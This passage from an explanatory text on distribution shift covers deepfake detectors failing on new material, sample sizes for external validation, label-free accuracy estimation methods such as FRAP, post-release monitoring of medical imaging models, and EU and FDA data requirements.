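The service misses only three more ill people, but it refers more than three times as many patients. A new threshold could reduce the referrals, but the service would then miss more cases. Choosing the threshold requires labelled images from the clinic.

### Deepfake detectors on circulating material

Detectors of faked images and videos face a target that keeps changing, as new generators replace the ones in their training data. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, tested them on material that users of social media and of the checking service TrueMedia.org had flagged in 2024 as possibly fake. The researchers labelled it by tracing original sources and looking for signs of manipulation. They left out items they could not settle. These are the AUCs of six public detectors, with the last column showing the result after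 further training on 60% of the new material and testing on the rest:

| Detector | Original test data | 2024 material | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT (video) | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| FTCN (video) | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Styleflow (video) | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| UFD (images) | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| DistilDIRE (images) | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| NPR (images) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

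The paper's abstract reports an average fall in AUC of 50% for video, but the figures in its table give 41%. Both percentages understate the failure because random guessing already has an AUC of 0.5. The video detectors lost 89% of their advantage over guessing, and the image detectors lost 92%.

The detectors retrained on the new dataset can serve as rough native models. GenConViT's AUC fell by 0.33. Retraining recovered 0.19 of that, which is the shortfall due to the change of dataset, and the remaining 0.14 reflects harder material. For NPR, retraining recovered 0.20 and the remaining drop was 0.25. The image detectors had only about 1,200 new images to learn from, so with a better native model, the share of their drop attributed to the change of dataset would probably be larger.

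How far these results apply depends on who uses the detector. People flagged the material because they could not easily judge it, so it resembles what a fact-checker receives. A social network that scans every upload would process far more ordinary photographs and a much smaller share of fakes. The best commercial image detector found 71% of the fakes, and 99% of its alarms were correct. Roughly 63% of the test images appear to be fake, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 1% of the real ones. If one upload in 1,000 were fake, the same rates would produce about 7 correct alarms and 100 false ones in every 10,000 uploads. The detector may wrongly flag a smaller share of ordinary photographs, but even then fewer than 99% of its alarms would be correct.

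Chandra and colleagues also excluded any file on which a detector failed to run, for instance because it found no face. This makes a detector look more useful than it would be to someone who needs an answer about every file.

### Testing before release

External validation tests a finished model on data from a site or population that was not used to develop it. The developer should first write down which images the model will be used on, for example every retinal photograph that nurses will take at 40 district clinics, including blurred ones. She then draws a random sample of these images and has people who haven't seen the model's answers label them by the rules that will apply in use. If the model rejects an image, she reports the rejection separately instead of dropping the image.

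If she expects an accuracy of *A* and wants a 95% margin of error of *m*, she needs about

*n* = 1.96² · *A*(1 − *A*)/*m*²

labelled images. For 80% accuracy and a margin of 3 points, this is 3.84 × 0.16/0.0009, or 683. The number doesn't depend on how many images the clinics take in total, as long as that is much larger than the sample.

Each subgroup needs its own 683 images, so four patient groups at each of three sites, or twelve subgroups, need 8,196. Estimating the difference between two groups to within 3 points takes 1,366 images from each, because both estimates contain sampling error. Only ill patients count when estimating the share of ill patients that the model finds. If 3% of patients are ill, finding 683 of them would require a random sample of nearly 23,000. If existing records identify ill patients, sampling them at a higher rate and weighting the results accordingly would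 require fewer images.

The formula also assumes independent images. Ten photographs of the same eye contain less information than photographs of ten different people's eyes. If each patient contributes *k* images and ρ is the correlation between the model's errors on two images of one patient, the required number of images grows by a factor of 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ. With ten images per patient and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, and the required number rises from 683 to about 2,500.

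The hospitals where a model is tested are a sample of all the hospitals where it might be used. If the model's accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 6 points, even a million images from a single hospital give its average accuracy over all hospitals only to within about 12 points. Testing at sixteen randomly chosen hospitals would reduce this to 3 points, plus the sampling error within each hospital. A developer who can test at only a few sites should report each one separately, because the average over three hospitals is a poor guide to accuracy at a fourth.

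A developer should keep at least one site unseen until the model and its threshold are final. Using that site's results to choose between two versions of the model makes the site part of development. WILDS avoids this by providing separate validation data, also from new cameras or hospitals, for choosing settings. The final site should differ from the training sites in the ways that future sites might, such as the make of scanner or the share of patients who are ill. If a shortcut the model learned in training also works at the final site, the test will not reveal that the model relies on it.

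### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labels from a new site may be slow or expensive to get, so researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from unlabelled images. The simplest method averages the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen answer, and uses that average as the estimated accuracy. This works only if the confidence is calibrated on the new site's images, meaning that the model is right on about 80% of the images where its confidence is 80%.

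Average thresholded confidence can estimate a model's error on target images even when its confidence is badly calibrated. Suppose a model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 labelled source images. The developer finds the confidence threshold that exactly 100 of these images fall below, perhaps 0.7. If 250 of 1,000 target images fall below 0.7, she estimates the target error as 25%. The method assumes only that the share of images below the threshold still matches the error rate on the target data. This assumption may fail for a model that relies on a shortcut, because the model can be just as confident when the background is misleading as when it is helpful.

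Another way to estimate error is to train two copies of a network from different random starting points and measure the share of target images on which they disagree. On familiar data, this share is often close to the actual error rate. On a new dataset, the copies may make the same mistakes. If both have learned to recognise cows by grass, they will give the same wrong label to a cow on a beach, and the error estimate will be too low.

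These methods use only the outputs of the model under test or of close copies. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, add an outside opinion from CLIP. Their method, FRAP, works as follows:

1. It rescales CLIP's scores for the classes until CLIP's probabilities on the target images are as close as possible to those of the tested model.
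2. For each image, it averages the two sets of probabilities, with more weight on whichever model is more confident. The result, *q*, stands in for the missing label.
3. It multiplies the tested model's probability for each class by *q* for that class and adds up the products. A high score means that the model agrees with the combined opinion.
4. It sets a threshold on labelled source images, as average thresholded confidence does, and counts the target images that score below it.

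Across 18 groups of shifted test data, FRAP's estimates were wrong by 6.5 percentage points on average. The average error was 6.7 points for the next best method, about 8.5 for thresholded confidence and 14.9 for disagreement between copies. FRAP was the most accurate in only six of the groups. On MNIST digits it was wrong by 12.4 points, while a simple method based on average confidence was wrong by 2.0.

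Part of FRAP's success comes from the tested model's own confidence. When Li and colleagues replaced CLIP with random probabilities, the average error rose only to 8.1 points, slightly below the error of thresholded confidence. CLIP and the tested model may also make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement is misleading.

For a model with 80% accuracy, labelling a random sample of about 24 target images would be about as informative as the best label-free method, which has an average error of 6.5 points. The typical absolute error from *n* labelled images is about 0.8 × √(0.16/*n*), which equals 6.5 points at that sample size. Label-free estimates make more sense when someone has to screen hundreds of sites and decide where to collect labels first, or when each label requires something like a household survey.

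None of these methods can detect a concept shift. If two clinics have identical photographs but different rules for what counts as disease, any label-free method gives the same estimate for both.

### Monitoring after release

After release, a developer can compare each week's images, confidence levels and predictions with those from the original test. One way is to train a dataset classifier to tell this week's images from last year's.

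The size of the change doesn't show how much harm it does, because the classifier may have detected a harmless difference, such as a new camera's slightly sharper files. With 100,000 images a week, a statistical test will also detect differences far too small to matter. Conversely, if a hospital adopts a stricter definition of pneumonia, some of the model's answers become wrong, but no image-based alarm goes off because the X-rays stay the same.

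An alarm is therefore a reason to label a fresh random sample. Regularly labelling a small sample also catches changes that set off no alarm. With 50 labelled images a week and 80% accuracy, each weekly estimate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large drop. Pooling the 700 images from 14 weeks reduces the margin to 3 points. To get a warning that is both fast and precise, a developer has to label more images each week.

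The choice of images to label matters as much as the number labeled. If doctors re-examine only the patients whom the system refers, they learn how many referrals were unnecessary but never find the patients it missed. In the Thai screening study, retina specialists checked every image, so they could also find missed cases. A service that can't afford this could check a random sample of the patients the system clears.

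### Legal requirements

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) requires the training, validation and test data for high-risk AI systems to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose, and as complete and free of errors as possible. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. As far as the purpose demands, they must reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where the system will be used. A large archive from one city hospital would therefore be a weak basis for a system meant for rural clinics. The Article sets no minimum sample size and no maximum drop in accuracy, so providers have to justify their own.

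These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start of the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as certain biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

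In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks medical device manufacturers to explain how their data represent the patients and conditions of intended use, to keep test data independent of development data, and to report performance for relevant subgroups. The FDA also discusses plans for monitoring a device after release, since changes in patients or equipment can lower its accuracy. These are recommendations, so a manufacturer may take another approach if it satisfies the law.
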